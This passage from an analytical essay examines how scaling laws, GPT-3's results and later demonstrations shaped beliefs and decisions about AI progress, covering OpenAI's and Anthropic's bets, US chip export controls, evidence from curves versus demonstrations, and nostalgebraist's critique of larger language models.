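Later estimates put the doubling time at six to ten months. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's 2018 figure was too short, and that the trend may already have been breaking down when OpenAI published it. So the argument was right that companies could not multiply their spending almost ninefold every year, but wrong about how soon they would run out of money, because its forecast depended entirely on the 2018 growth rate.

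The reasoning also had a gap, because a training budget that can't grow ninefold a year can still grow threefold, and progress can continue when compute grows more slowly. The argument was also missing how much developers gained from each unit of compute, which improved with better algorithms and the Chinchilla correction.

A doubling of compute every 3.4 months could also make someone expect very rapid progress. If the power law held, developers would have enough compute to halve GPT-3's loss within about six years, but the run would cost nearly $500 billion even after allowing for cheaper chips. The same calculation could therefore support optimism because of the date or scepticism because of the price.

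### OpenAI's decision to train GPT-3

Documents from the time show that OpenAI had a quantitative case for a very large model before it announced GPT-3. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended larger models four months earlier, and GPT-3 was consistent with that advice. The scaling-law and GPT-3 papers don't record who decided to build it or what persuaded them, so we have to rely on later accounts for that.

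In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, prepared for the US Senate, Kaplan (2023) writes that the future founders of Anthropic noticed in the mid-2010s that larger AI systems were consistently smarter. He says several of them made the idea precise in 2019 with scaling laws.

In *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), the investor Anjney Midha asks Amodei what in the scaling-law experiments gave him so much confidence. Amodei answers that for him the moment was GPT-2, in 2019. Given five examples of English-to-French translation, the model would attempt a sixth. The result was so poor that looking up each word in a dictionary might have worked better, but GPT-2 had picked up the pattern. Amodei read this demonstration as part of a trend and saw no reason why larger models shouldn't keep improving.

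Karen Hao describes the decision in a later book about OpenAI. Researchers at the time considered a few dozen specialised chips a lot. Microsoft was about to supply a computer with 10,000, and Amodei wanted to use all of them for one language model. Many colleagues doubted that it would work, and some preferred to scale up more gradually. The company's leaders backed Amodei for different reasons. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wanted to test his own ideas about scale, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to make the biggest bet possible. Amodei himself wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over its rivals, and had told Hao in 2019 that research on human values needed a model strong enough to hold a meaningful conversation.

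On this account, the scaling laws made the plan defensible, but people inside OpenAI with access to the same results still disagreed about how large the next step should be.

### The founders of Anthropic

The group that left to found Anthropic in 2021 included Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei from the scaling-law paper, and Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, who were listed first and second on the GPT-3 paper. The papers establish what they knew when they left, but the accounts of how they reasoned date from late 2023, a year after ChatGPT had made their bet look good.

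Midha recalls a phone call from Amodei and Brown about three years before the 2023 interview. When he asked what they needed to get started, Amodei said about $500. Midha took this to mean $500,000 and said he could probably find it, but Amodei meant $500 million. At Finnveden's price of compute, that amount would have been enough to train GPT-3 about 380 times, though a company also has to pay for staff and failed experiments.

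Kaplan explained why a company concerned with safety would need to build large models itself. The most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level, so researchers have to study how safety methods change as models grow. He acknowledged the risk that such a company would speed up development of the technology it was worried about.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after falling out with its leadership. Their belief in scaling can explain why they wanted so much money, but not why they left, since OpenAI was betting on scale too.

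### Companies that could afford it and waited

The largest technology companies could afford to do the same. Finnveden put DeepMind's yearly spending at close to $1 billion and Google's research budget at about $30 billion. Google's budget would have covered GPT-3's training run more than 20,000 times.

According to Hao, GPT-3 caught the attention of researchers at several of these companies but not most executives. Jeff Dean, then head of research at Google, urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model, but Google's leaders did not adopt the plan until after ChatGPT's release. Researchers at Meta asked for resources, were turned down and gathered what compute they could. Large Chinese companies added language models to their existing projects without reorganising around them. DeepMind responded sooner. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI, had already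 circulated a memo in favour of scaling language models, and GPT-3 led the laboratory to give the idea more resources.

Google and DeepMind both made serious attempts to scale up language models before ChatGPT. DeepMind trained Gopher, and by April 2022 Google had trained PaLM with about eight times GPT-3's compute. But Google treated large models as one research programme among several, while OpenAI and Anthropic organised themselves around them.

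All these companies could read the same two papers, which predicted a lower loss. To act on this prediction, an executive also had to believe that a lower loss would lead to something worth selling, and in 2020 there was much less evidence for that.

### The chip export controls

On 7 October 2022, less than eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, the Biden administration restricted the sale of advanced chips to China. *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (Rasser and Wolf, 2022) describes a rule with five main parts. One barred anyone without a US licence from supplying China with leading graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks. This included chips made abroad, since every chip factory uses some American equipment. Three others restricted chip-making machines, their components, and technical help from Americans. The last covered chips for supercomputers and for 28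 companies that had supported the Chinese military's high-performance computing.

Ben Buchanan, who worked on the policy in the White House, links it directly to the events of 2020. In late 2025 he told Schneider, in *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, that the scaling-law paper had "put real math behind the intuition" about computing power, and that GPT-3 was further evidence that large investments would pay off. This convinced him and others about to join the administration. He names Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan and Teddy Collins as part of the small group that arrived in 2021 with this conviction, and says they spent that year and the next getting the controls in place.

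Buchanan gave this account five years after the events and with evident pride, but an article he published in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020 supports some of it. "The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong" argued that the government should worry less about data and more about computing power. So he held the main idea before he joined the administration and well before ChatGPT. The article can't show how much the idea mattered to the officials who had to approve the rule.

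The Commerce Department's official reasons were different. It said it wanted to limit China's ability to produce advanced military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, to improve its military planning and autonomous weapons, and to commit human rights abuses. It mentioned AI as a military tool and did not mention general intelligence. Buchanan himself says that the government's case rested on nuclear weapons and code-breaking before it considered very powerful AI, and that the controls made sense without assuming such AI would arrive.

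These motives are at least partly real. Designing modern weapons takes supercomputers, and several parts of the rule would be odd choices if its only aim were to slow the training of language models. Rasser and Wolf also give other explanations for the timing, including the release of the H100, a much better chip than its predecessor; China's efforts to build its own chip industry; and talks with the Dutch and Japanese governments that had not produced an agreement.

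Opponents also used the compute trend to argue for waiting. If the compute needed for a leading model doubled about every ten months, they said, China would depend more on foreign chips each year, so the United States would gain by keeping the threat in reserve. Rasser and Wolf answered that nobody could be sure the trend would last, because researchers had good reason to look for methods that needed less compute and might find them by combining deep learning with other approaches. Their case for acting at once therefore relied partly on doubting the trend that had convinced Buchanan.

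The best-supported conclusion is that the scaling laws gave a few officials a reason to target computing power and to push for controls early, while military concerns were enough to justify the rule to people who had no view on scaling. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) later explained in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* why chips suit this purpose. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that governments can count and withhold, and a few companies dominate the main steps in making them. Chips would have these properties even if the scaling laws were false, but controlling them would then do much less to limit what a country's AI developers could achieve.

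## Why did a trend persuade some people more than a demonstration?

Buchanan, Cotra and Finnveden all reasoned from curves, although the stories and web pages GPT-3 produced were easier to grasp and reached far more people. There are good reasons to give a curve more weight than a demonstration. A curve is harder to cherry-pick, and people can use it to make forecasts that could prove wrong, estimate what further progress would cost, and get some idea of how far off the next step is. But not every curve has these advantages, and some of the best-known believers in scaling say a demonstration convinced them.

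### Picking the winners

A hand-picked success is weak evidence because a poor system can produce one too. Suppose a program succeeds on one attempt in a hundred. Someone who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting at least one success to post online, and readers who see only that post can't tell the program from one that nearly always works.

The mathematician Terence Tao told Patel in an interview earlier in 2026 (*Terence Tao*) that AI tools had helped to solve about 50 of the roughly 1,100 problems left by Paul Erdős. People who followed the successes on social media saw one decades-old problem after another being solved, but systematic studies found that a tool had a 1% or 2% chance of solving any given problem. With enough attempts, Tao said, "you just pick the winners." He wanted researchers to agree on standard sets of problems, so that nobody had to rely on companies that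 publish their successes but not their failures.

In October 2026 OpenAI went some way towards this with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which released a large collection of new results along with statistics on how many problems the company's model had attempted. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), the model attempted about 4,000 problems, and the collection contains 722 manuscripts in 372 sets of related results. If each set answers one problem, the model succeeded about 9% of the time. That isn't directly comparable with Tao's 1% or 2%, because the problems were different. But when failures are published along with successes, readers can calculate a success rate, and the rates from a few successive models would form a trend.

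Curves can involve selection too. The loss curve in the GPT-3 paper involves about as little as such evidence can, since it shows all eight models, all trained on the same mixture of text. Kaplan's compute curve followed only the best model at each budget, and the team left embeddings out of the parameter count because the points then made a straighter line. A laboratory can also choose which quantity to plot and over what range, and it doesn't have to publish a curve that bends.

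Some of GPT-3's demonstrations involved no selection. The arithmetic tests, for example, used 2,000 random problems of each kind and counted every answer. So the useful distinction is between selected and unselected results, although most of the selected results in the summer of 2020 happened to be demonstrations.

### A forecast that could have failed

A forecast gives better protection against selection. Kaplan's formula of January 2020 had predicted GPT-3's loss, and the actual loss came close to the prediction. Informed people thought the result could have been different. Gwern, for example, had looked at other large language models, including Google's T5 and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, and thought the curve had already started to bend. Nobody had made a comparable forecast about the demonstrations, such as how funny GPT-3's parody of Jerome K. Jerome would be, so they could not fall short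 of one.

A formula can pass a test and still be wrong, as an example from Tao's interview with Patel shows. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler used data for six planets to find that the time a planet takes to go round the Sun is proportional to a fixed power of its distance from the Sun. Later Johann Bode fitted a different formula to the planets' distances, and it implied that a planet was missing between Mars and Jupiter. When William Herschel discovered Uranus, its distance matched the formula. Then astronomers found Ceres in the gap between Mars and Jupiter. People got very excited, but Neptune was later found far from where the formula predicted.

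Tao thinks Bode's law was a numerical fluke, and that Kepler was lucky that six points led him to the right answer. Newton later explained why Kepler's law holds, but Bode's law never got such an explanation. The scaling laws fall in between. They rest on far more than six points, but theorists don't yet have an explanation that reliably gives the measured exponents. GPT-3's result was therefore a good reason to trust the curve for the next few tenfold increases in compute, but a weaker reason to trust it much further out.

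Research on forecasting gives some general support for trusting curves. Since the 1950s, when the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' judgements of their patients with simple statistical formulas, studies in many fields have mostly found the formulas at least as accurate. GPT-3's result on the LAMBADA test is another example. Bisk and colleagues had judged from one small gain on the test that making models much larger was not the way forward, but GPT-3 then easily beat the record.

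A cautious forecaster might reasonably avoid relying heavily on this research, because Meehl's formulas predicted new cases that resembled the old ones, such as another patient at the same kind of clinic. A scaling law predicts the loss of models larger than any in the data, which is closer to predicting where Neptune will be. Sceptics could also extrapolate. Several periods of excitement about AI had ended in disappointment, and someone who took those as the relevant trend would have expected to be disappointed again.

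### How far should each kind of evidence move someone?

A small calculation makes the difference clearer. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose someone in early 2020 gives a 20% chance that loss will stay on the curve for several more tenfold increases in compute. This person then learns one of two things:

- GPT-3 landed on the forecast curve. The chance of this is 0.9 if the trend is going to continue and 0.2 if it isn't.
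- GPT-3 wrote an impressive story, which somebody picked out and posted. The chance of this is also 0.9 if the trend is going to continue, but it is 0.7 if it isn't, because a model that had fallen off the curve could still write a good story now and then.

Now imagine 1,000 possible worlds, in 200 of which the trend continues.

| | Worlds where the trend continues | Worlds where it breaks | Chance that it continues |
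|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| GPT-3 lands on the curve | 180 | 160 | 180/340, or 53% |
| Someone posts an impressive story | 180 | 560 | 180/740, or 24% |

A believer in the trend would have expected both the result on the curve and the story. The result on the curve is stronger evidence because a disbeliever would not have expected it. The believer would have given that result 4.5 times the probability the disbeliever gave it, compared with about 1.3 times for the story. It would therefore take six stories to match one result on the curve, and only if the stories were independent, which six samples from the same model are not.

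How confident people were beforehand also matters a lot. After the same on-curve result, someone who began at 2% would end at 8%, and someone who began at 50% would end at 82%. Amodei remembers being about 50% confident in 2019. The many researchers who saw GPT-3 and didn't change their minds were not necessarily careless, since they may just have started out much more doubtful.

The number most open to dispute is the 0.2 probability that a sceptic would have given to GPT-3 landing on the curve. Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to hold until models reached roughly a trillion parameters, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. A sceptic who expected the break at a trillion would have thought GPT-3 quite likely to land on the curve anyway. If that sceptic put the probability at 0.7, the on-curve result was exactly as strong as the story as evidence, and it should have moved them from 20% to 24%.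 A demonstration can also be as strong as a curve if it would have been very unlikely were the sceptic right. Getting 80% of 2,000 random 3-digit additions right is much harder to explain away than one good story.

### Why the curve says less about general intelligence

The calculation so far covers only whether loss keeps falling. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that scale is enough for general intelligence in a quarter of the worlds where the trend continues. That is 50 of the 1,000 worlds, or 5%. GPT-3 lands on the curve in 340 worlds, including 45 of those 50, so seeing that result raises the chance that scale is enough to 13%.

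That is a real increase, but even if further results made it certain that the trend would continue, the chance that scale is enough would only reach 25%. The curve would look the same if models kept getting better at predicting text but never learned to run a research project. Raising the chance above 25% takes evidence about what models can do, which average loss doesn't measure.

It is easy to mistake a claim about prediction for a claim about intelligence. The sociologist MacKenzie (2026), in *AI's Scale*, quotes a February 2025 blog post in which Sam Altman says that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it. The scaling laws that Altman goes on to cite describe how well a model predicts the next token, not how intelligent it is, so someone can accept them completely and still reject his statement.

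Later successes don't prove the case for scale alone either, because developers changed much more than the size of their models. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared collections of training text and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did, and most of the gains in data came from better filtering and model-generated text. Kaplan's curves were for a fixed kind of data. Patel says that even after all these changes, GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job, though it can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

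### What more money will buy, and how soon

The curve appeals to people who set budgets mainly because it lets them estimate what further progress would cost, which they can't do from a demonstration such as a web page with a button that looks like a watermelon. In his 2023 conversation with Midha, Amodei said that the most expensive models then cost about $100 million. He expected $1 billion models the next year and models costing several billion, perhaps even $10 billion, in 2025, and he thought this spending would bring a huge increase in capabilities if the scaling laws continued.

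Altman made the case even more simply in the 2025 blog post, writing that "you can spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains." MacKenzie replies that the word "log" should give readers pause, since it means diminishing returns. MacKenzie suggests that companies keep paying anyway either because they believe the winner will take the whole market, making even a slightly better model worth a fortune, or because they hope a small improvement will suddenly produce a dramatic change in what AI can do. Neither belief comes from the curve, which shows what a lower loss costs but leaves the buyer to decide what it is worth. This is probably why Google's leaders, who could easily afford a model like GPT-3, weren't in a hurry to build a bigger one.

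A different weakness of demonstrations is that they give little idea of whether the next achievement is close. Tao compared mathematics to a mountain range in the dark, with some walls three feet high and some cliffs a mile high, and AI tools to machines that can jump two metres. They clear the low walls and fail at the rest, and because they leave no partial progress behind, nobody can tell how close they came.

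AI had solved some Erdős problems entirely on its own for about a month, but by the time of that interview the solutions seemed to have stopped, even though Tao knew of three separate attempts to run leading models on every problem in the set. Tao guessed that a few more would be solved after the next big advance in models. OpenAI's hundreds of results came out that October. Someone who judged only by the latest demonstrations would have seen a plateau shortly before those results.

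A loss curve wouldn't have given the date either, but trends in ability come closer. In *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a talk published by CBMM, a research centre at MIT, the speaker says the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles about every seven months. If that trend continues, a model would be able to do a full day of intellectual work, with a 50% chance of success, in early 2027. The speaker found this compelling "if you believe in straight lines on log plots". Each point on the trend line comes from a set of demonstrations, scored in the same way for every model.

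### Believers who pointed to demonstrations

Curves don't seem to have been simply more persuasive than demonstrations, because Amodei, who was among the people who knew the curves best, credits GPT-2's poor French translation with convincing him. He recalled in a conversation with Midha that he and his colleagues took the translation for the start of something amazing, while others saw "a bot that translates really badly."

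Both groups had the same evidence, so the translation can't have settled the matter by itself. Amodei had already watched speech recognition, video games and robotics improve steadily with scale, so he took a poor translation as an early point in another such trend. Someone without that background had no reason to see a trend.

Amodei was most surprised that GPT-3 could write simple Python programs, because the conventional wisdom was that language models couldn't reason. GPT-3 could have memorised much of the code, but it could also handle new situations and write programs that didn't exist anywhere on GitHub, the main site where programmers share their work. Python made up somewhere between 0.1% and 1% of the training text, and nobody had made any effort to include it. Amodei reasoned that if so little data gave such good results, a larger model trained on much more code would do far better.

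Even someone who believed in the curve could be surprised that the model wrote Python, because the curve did not predict programming ability. This counts against the idea that a trend only changes how people interpret demonstrations. Amodei could see from the loss that the model was getting better at prediction, and he took the code as a sign that something like reasoning was coming with it. However, he gave this account in 2023, when programming was already an important use of these models, and that may have made the Python seem more significant in his memory.

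Gwern also relied on both kinds of evidence. Gwern calls the predictability of scaling striking and says it "makes scaling models more like statistics than AI". But the essay's first section is headed "Read The Samples", and Gwern warns there that the paper's benchmark graphs don't give a good feel for what GPT-3 can do. Gwern recommends reading OpenAI's random samples or, better still, Gwern's own collection of GPT-3's creative writing. The random samples were better evidence of how often GPT-3 wrote well, but a collection of successes is enough to show whether it could do something at all.

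### Patel's change of mind

Dwarkesh Patel is a more recent case, and one that doesn't fit well with the view that people are persuaded mainly by curves. He had known about the scaling laws for years, but in early 2026 he pointed out to Amodei that reinforcement learning had no publicly known scaling law, and asked why someone who had watched AI improve since 2012 shouldn't expect a human-like agent in ten years instead of one.

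Patel (2026) changed his forecast for AI between August and November. Earlier in the year, he writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He calls the speed of progress in mathematics a really important reason for the change. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 they started on open Erdős problems, and by the autumn one had taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which a foundation had offered $1 million each.

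This proof is much better evidence than a good story on Twitter. Mathematicians had chosen the problem long before the model existed, and the proof's correctness doesn't depend on how many other problems the model failed to solve. Tao had predicted that an AI might solve one or two prestigious problems by luck, through a shortcut everyone had missed, and then disappoint people who tried it on their own favourite problems. But luck is a poor explanation for OpenAI's hundreds of results.

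Patel's list is also a trend of a sort, since each year's achievement is harder than the last. But it has no scale or formula, and he chose the milestones afterwards. Nobody could have used the gold medal of 2025 to calculate that a Millennium Prize problem would be solved in 2026. Like Irpan in 2020, he also had several reasons, not only the results in mathematics. One was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had doubled in speed within a year.

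The argument is weaker when it moves from mathematics to other fields. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, objects that AI is starting to automate proof but has shown very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that AI research depends less on such questions than mathematics does, because laboratories mostly want to know whether a change makes training more efficient or a model smarter. Cindy Wu, a critic of the essay, objected that most of the work is in defining a measure that a system can't game. Patel replied that loss on text kept out of training is an "extremely verifiable" measure of progress in pretraining. On this view, the loss curve becomes a target for automated researchers. The proofs don't settle that dispute, because mathematicians already had a reliable way to check the answers.

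Other well-informed people drew different conclusions from the same results. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gives a more than 50% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 by speeding up its own development. Ege Erdil, who helped find the errors in the Chinchilla formula, gives about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Both agree that this is not a huge difference and that society needs a plan either way.

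### Reading mixed evidence

One reason people can disagree about the same evidence is what psychologists call biased assimilation, the tendency to judge evidence more favourably when it supports what one already believes. In one experiment, Lord and colleagues gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two short reports, one finding that it deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. Each side thought the study it agreed with was better and said afterwards that it had become more sure of its view.

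Greitemeyer (2014), in *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, ran a similar experiment with 662 students, about whether violent video games cause aggression. On a scale from 1 to 7, believers rated a study that found an effect at 4.7 and one that found none at 3.2. Sceptics rated them at 3.4 and 4.2. Both sides again reported becoming slightly more convinced. But Greitemeyer also measured their beliefs before and after, on a scale from −5 to +5, and these had moved closer together, so people had learned something from the evidence they disliked. The believers' average fell from 2.4 to 2.0 and the sceptics' rose from −1.0 to −0.7.

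The GPT-3 paper was similarly mixed evidence. It reported a loss on the forecast curve and perfect two-digit addition, but a score no better than chance on the meanings of words. *When the Shot Backfires* describes the concern that people who see evidence for and against a belief side by side will pick the half that suits them. Both nostalgebraist and Kokotajlo could find plenty in the paper to support their views. If Greitemeyer's result applies here, they may also have ended up closer together than they sounded. That would fit with nostalgebraist later withdrawing the harshest claim.

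Bias is only one possible explanation. *Reasoning about climate change* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2023) points out that studies of politically motivated reasoning often fail to separate people's loyalties from what they already believed about the world. A researcher who has seen many promising methods stall has a reason to check a surprising result more carefully, and would do so even with nothing at stake. Similarly, *Knowledge through social networks* notes that when members of a like-minded group become more extreme after a discussion, they may be responding to information they hadn't heard before.

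People can also read curves selectively. In one of three experiments in *Motivated Attention in Climate Change Perception and Action*, liberals looked more at the rising part of a temperature graph, relative to the flat part, than conservatives did. They also gave higher estimates of how much the world had warmed. Inverse's *Misinterpretation of Climate Data Comes Down to Political Loyalty* describes a NASA graph of Arctic sea ice that misled readers because its last point went up while the overall trend went down. Similarly, one person can focus on how straight a scaling curve is, and another on how little the loss falls with each tenfold increase in scale. None of these experiments tested AI researchers, so they illustrate a risk but can't establish that either side in 2020 was biased.

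### Who had something to gain?

Their backgrounds may have made some people readier to trust a straight line. Midha told Amodei that four of Anthropic's first seven co-founders had trained in physics, where researchers routinely fit simple laws to messy data. Amodei gave a different reason for hiring physicists, saying that in a young, fast-moving field, talented generalists often do better than people with long experience, whose prior knowledge can even be a disadvantage. Inexperience might explain why newcomers took the curves seriously sooner, but it might equally have left them less aware of earlier methods that had looked promising and then stalled.

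Physicists don't all draw the same conclusion, either. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI* reports that Roberts, a physicist, thinks ideas from physics, such as statistical averaging, can explain how AI systems work, and suggests that the field may shift back from scale towards new ideas.

Money is a more serious reason for suspicion. A company that wants billions of dollars for computers can use a graph on which more computing always helps. OpenAI's leaders also believed in scale before they had the graph. MacKenzie quotes Altman saying it took a "like, religious, level of belief" to think the improvement wouldn't stop, and describes the 2020 measurements as a test of a faith the company already held.

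In *Cracking the ‘Empire of AI’*, an interview with Brodsky, Karen Hao describes OpenAI's devotion to scale as the product of its leaders' belief system as well as a technical conclusion, and calls Sutskever a deep learning absolutist. IE University's *How AI Companies Became Empires* summarises her case that the industry's growing demand for electricity follows from a particular bet on size, not from a law of nature. She told Scientific American, for *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, that she would prefer specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and needed relatively few chips to train.

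A scaling law predicts what will happen to the loss if a developer spends the money, but Hao is right that developers can choose not to spend it. AlphaFold shows that a smaller system can be extremely valuable, although it wasn't an attempt at general ability and doesn't show that loss will stop falling. It is therefore better evidence about what companies should build than about whether the curve is correct.

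University researchers also had a personal stake in the question. Gwern estimated that training GPT-3 cost about $5 million, and mocked academics who said the field should stick to research that a poor goatherd could run on an old laptop with solar panels. The jibe has some truth in it, because if progress depended mainly on enormous computers, many researchers' skills would be worth less and they would be unable to run most of the important experiments.

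But they also had a good reason for doubt that had nothing to do with their careers, which was that they couldn't repeat the experiment. Hao told Brodsky that as training datasets grew and companies became more secretive, researchers could no longer be sure that test material hadn't also been in the training text. A bug in OpenAI's filtering had let that happen with GPT-3. Scientists should somewhat discount a result they can't check when it comes from the company that profits from it.

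The best answer to that worry came from OpenAI's competitors. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found power laws in 2017, before OpenAI had a large language model to promote. In 2022 DeepMind, which had a strong incentive to show that its rival had made a mistake, trained more than 400 models of its own. It found that OpenAI had misjudged the balance between model size and data, but also that loss kept falling predictably as compute grew.

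## Does a falling loss tell us what a model will be able to do?

A developer who trusts the loss curve still needs to know what a model trained with more compute will be able to do, since customers pay for working code or a good translation rather than a low loss. In 2020, the case that abilities would improve as loss fell rested mainly on an argument about what good prediction requires.

### From prediction to understanding

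Gwern presents the argument as a story about what a model learns during training, using illustrative figures in bits per character (one bit is 0.69 nats).

| What the model has learned so far | Loss (bits per character) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How often letters and spaces occur | about 5 |
| The spelling of words | 3–4 |
| Which words tend to occur together | under 3 |
| Enough grammar for sentences to make sense | about 2 |
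| Style, genre and consistent pronouns | 1–2 |
| As much as a person | about 0.7 |

The early reductions in loss are large and easy, but later ones are tiny, even when they matter a lot to a reader. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things," a model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" adds one bit to its loss on that word, which is less than 0.02 bits per character over the whole sentence. Forgetting whether a character is alive or dead raises the average loss by far less. Gwern therefore expects the last small reductions to require real understanding.

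The weak point is that Gwern imagines a model matching a person on every string of text, while a loss is an average. A model can predict names, quotations and boilerplate better than people do, predict reasoning worse, and have the same average loss. GPT-3 may have done roughly this. Its loss of 1.73 nats per token is 2.5 bits, and a token of English averages about four characters, so its loss was roughly 0.6 bits per character. That is slightly better than the human figure, yet GPT-3 couldn't tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. The human figure is very rough (Claude Shannon's estimate in 1951 was 0.6 to 1.3 bits) and the texts were different, so this doesn't show that GPT-3 predicted better than people. But it suggests that a human-level average loss is a poor sign of human-level understanding.

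### Did GPT-3 halve the loss?

Another reason Gwern took the argument seriously was that GPT-3 had gained so much ability from what he thought was a halving of GPT-2's loss. The loss had actually fallen by about a quarter, and the larger figure came from comparing a number in bits with one in nats.

The claim is nearly right if we restate it in terms of perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty as the model's predictions. GPT-2's perplexity was about 10 and GPT-3's about 5.6, but these figures come from two different collections of web text. The notes to Gwern's essay give perplexities for two tests that OpenAI ran on both models, and the losses below are calculated from those.

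| Text | Perplexity, GPT-2 to GPT-3 | Loss in nats, GPT-2 to GPT-3 | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text (two collections) | 10 to 5.6 | 2.30 to 1.73 | 25% |
| Penn Treebank, a standard set of text | 35.7 to 20.5 | 3.58 to 3.02 | 16% |
| LAMBADA, with no examples in the prompt | 8.6 to 3.0 | 2.15 to 1.10 | 49% |

The loss halved on LAMBADA, where predicting the last word requires understanding the whole passage. This fits Gwern's view that a modest fall in average loss can hide a much larger improvement on the hard parts, though LAMBADA is only one test.

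Gwern asked what another 30% fall in loss would bring if the last 50% had brought so much. Corrected to consistent units, the last fall was only 25%. The GPT-3 formula predicts a loss of 1.24 nats for a model with a thousand times more compute, a fall of 28%, so the next fall would be slightly larger than the last.

But measuring improvement as a percentage of the whole loss doesn't make sense when the loss has a floor. On DeepMind's text, the refitted Chinchilla formula puts that floor only 9% below Gopher's loss, so no amount of compute could cut Gopher's loss by 28%. The same problem affects Gwern's estimate that matching people would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, which Gwern calls an irresponsible extrapolation. When asked what abilities a given fall in loss would bring, Gwern said "I don't know", and that nobody else did either.

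### nostalgebraist's reply

nostalgebraist (2021) took up this last question in *larger language models may disappoint you*, an unfinished draft that breaks the enthusiasts' argument into four steps:

1. Loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data, without any new ideas.
2. It could fall all the way to the floor, where only the real randomness of text is left.
3. A model at the floor would have a large share of all human abilities, because it would have to predict mathematics textbooks, debates between leading economists and translations between any two languages.
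4. The loss falls fast enough for models to become noticeably smarter at a scale somebody can afford.

nostalgebraist accepts the first three steps and rejects the fourth. If a noticeable gain in intelligence takes ten times the compute, the argument is urgent. If most of the abilities we care about are in the last sliver of loss above the floor, it may never matter in practice.

The evidence for step four was that GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2, and nostalgebraist thought prompting was a bad way to test this. Training rewards a model for continuing a text as its writer would, mistakes included, so a model may answer wrongly only because the prompt resembles the work of someone who would get it wrong. Conversely, a larger model may score higher because it is better at guessing which task the tester intends. The blogger janus had found that when GPT-3 failed to translate French with no examples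 in the prompt, it had often repeated the French or printed a blank line instead of attempting a translation. The examples seemed to help mainly by making the request clear.

nostalgebraist wanted researchers to train models briefly on the task itself, which is more like putting food at the end of a maze. BERT-Large, tested that way, did about as well as GPT-3 on most tasks at a five-hundredth of the size. So either GPT-3 could do much more than the prompts had revealed, or making a model 500 times larger had added very little.

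One of nostalgebraist's experiments shows how much a model's apparent knowledge depends on the test. OpenAI had reported that models with 100 million parameters identified every US president as George Washington, and that models needed about 3 billion parameters to get the order right. Instead, nostalgebraist gave the models a plain list of presidents with their dates and looked at the probabilities for each next name. When small models ranked the wrong name first, the right one was often in their top ten, so knowledge that had seemed to arrive in stages was growing gradually.

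The formula for loss gives a reason to expect this. Raising the probability of a correct token from 0.01 to 0.11 lowers the loss by 2.4 nats, while raising it from 0.89 to 0.99 lowers it by only 0.1. Training therefore mostly improves whatever a model does worst, and nostalgebraist expected every skill to improve gradually from a very low level rather than appear suddenly. Larger models would go longer before writing nonsense, but the nonsense would be just as bad. In the post's example, GPT-3 summarises a Harry Potter film and has Dumbledore die, then turn up alive in the hospital wing.

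nostalgebraist predicted that:

- future models would automate all the routine language work one could imagine giving to GPT-3, and people would make wonderful things with them;
- GPT-4 would still bring Dumbledore back from the dead, a little less often;
- larger models wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-2 wasn't, and little would come of their abstract reasoning.

The first two have held up well. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it acknowledged that the model still invented facts and made errors in reasoning. The third looks badly wrong after a year in which, by Patel's account, an AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem and OpenAI released hundreds of smaller results. nostalgebraist has a partial defence, because the prediction was about larger language models, and developers also trained the later systems heavily with reinforcement learning. In the comments, nostalgebraist had said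 that language models lacked a critic that could read a train of thought and throw it out. Today's reasoning models do roughly this when they draft, check and retract their work. The prediction failed as a description of AI in 2026, but we can't tell how far it would have failed for models trained only to predict text.

nostalgebraist had doubts before publishing. The post says that it is very hard to find a skill that scaling switches on, with arithmetic the only known exception. A note added in November 2021 reports preliminary results from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks that many researchers had contributed. On two of the four tasks shown, performance had jumped at around 100 billion parameters.

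janus replied with an explanation of how steady progress could produce such jumps. Suppose a task takes 100 tokens and one bad token ruins it. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time completes the task about 3 times in 100,000. At 99% per token it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. nostalgebraist hadn't thought of this, and asked in return why the quality of ordinary writing, which also takes many tokens, improves so smoothly. Part of the answer is probably that a slightly odd word doesn't ruin a paragraph, whereas a wrong digit ruins a sum.

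### The argument over GPT-3 in late 2021

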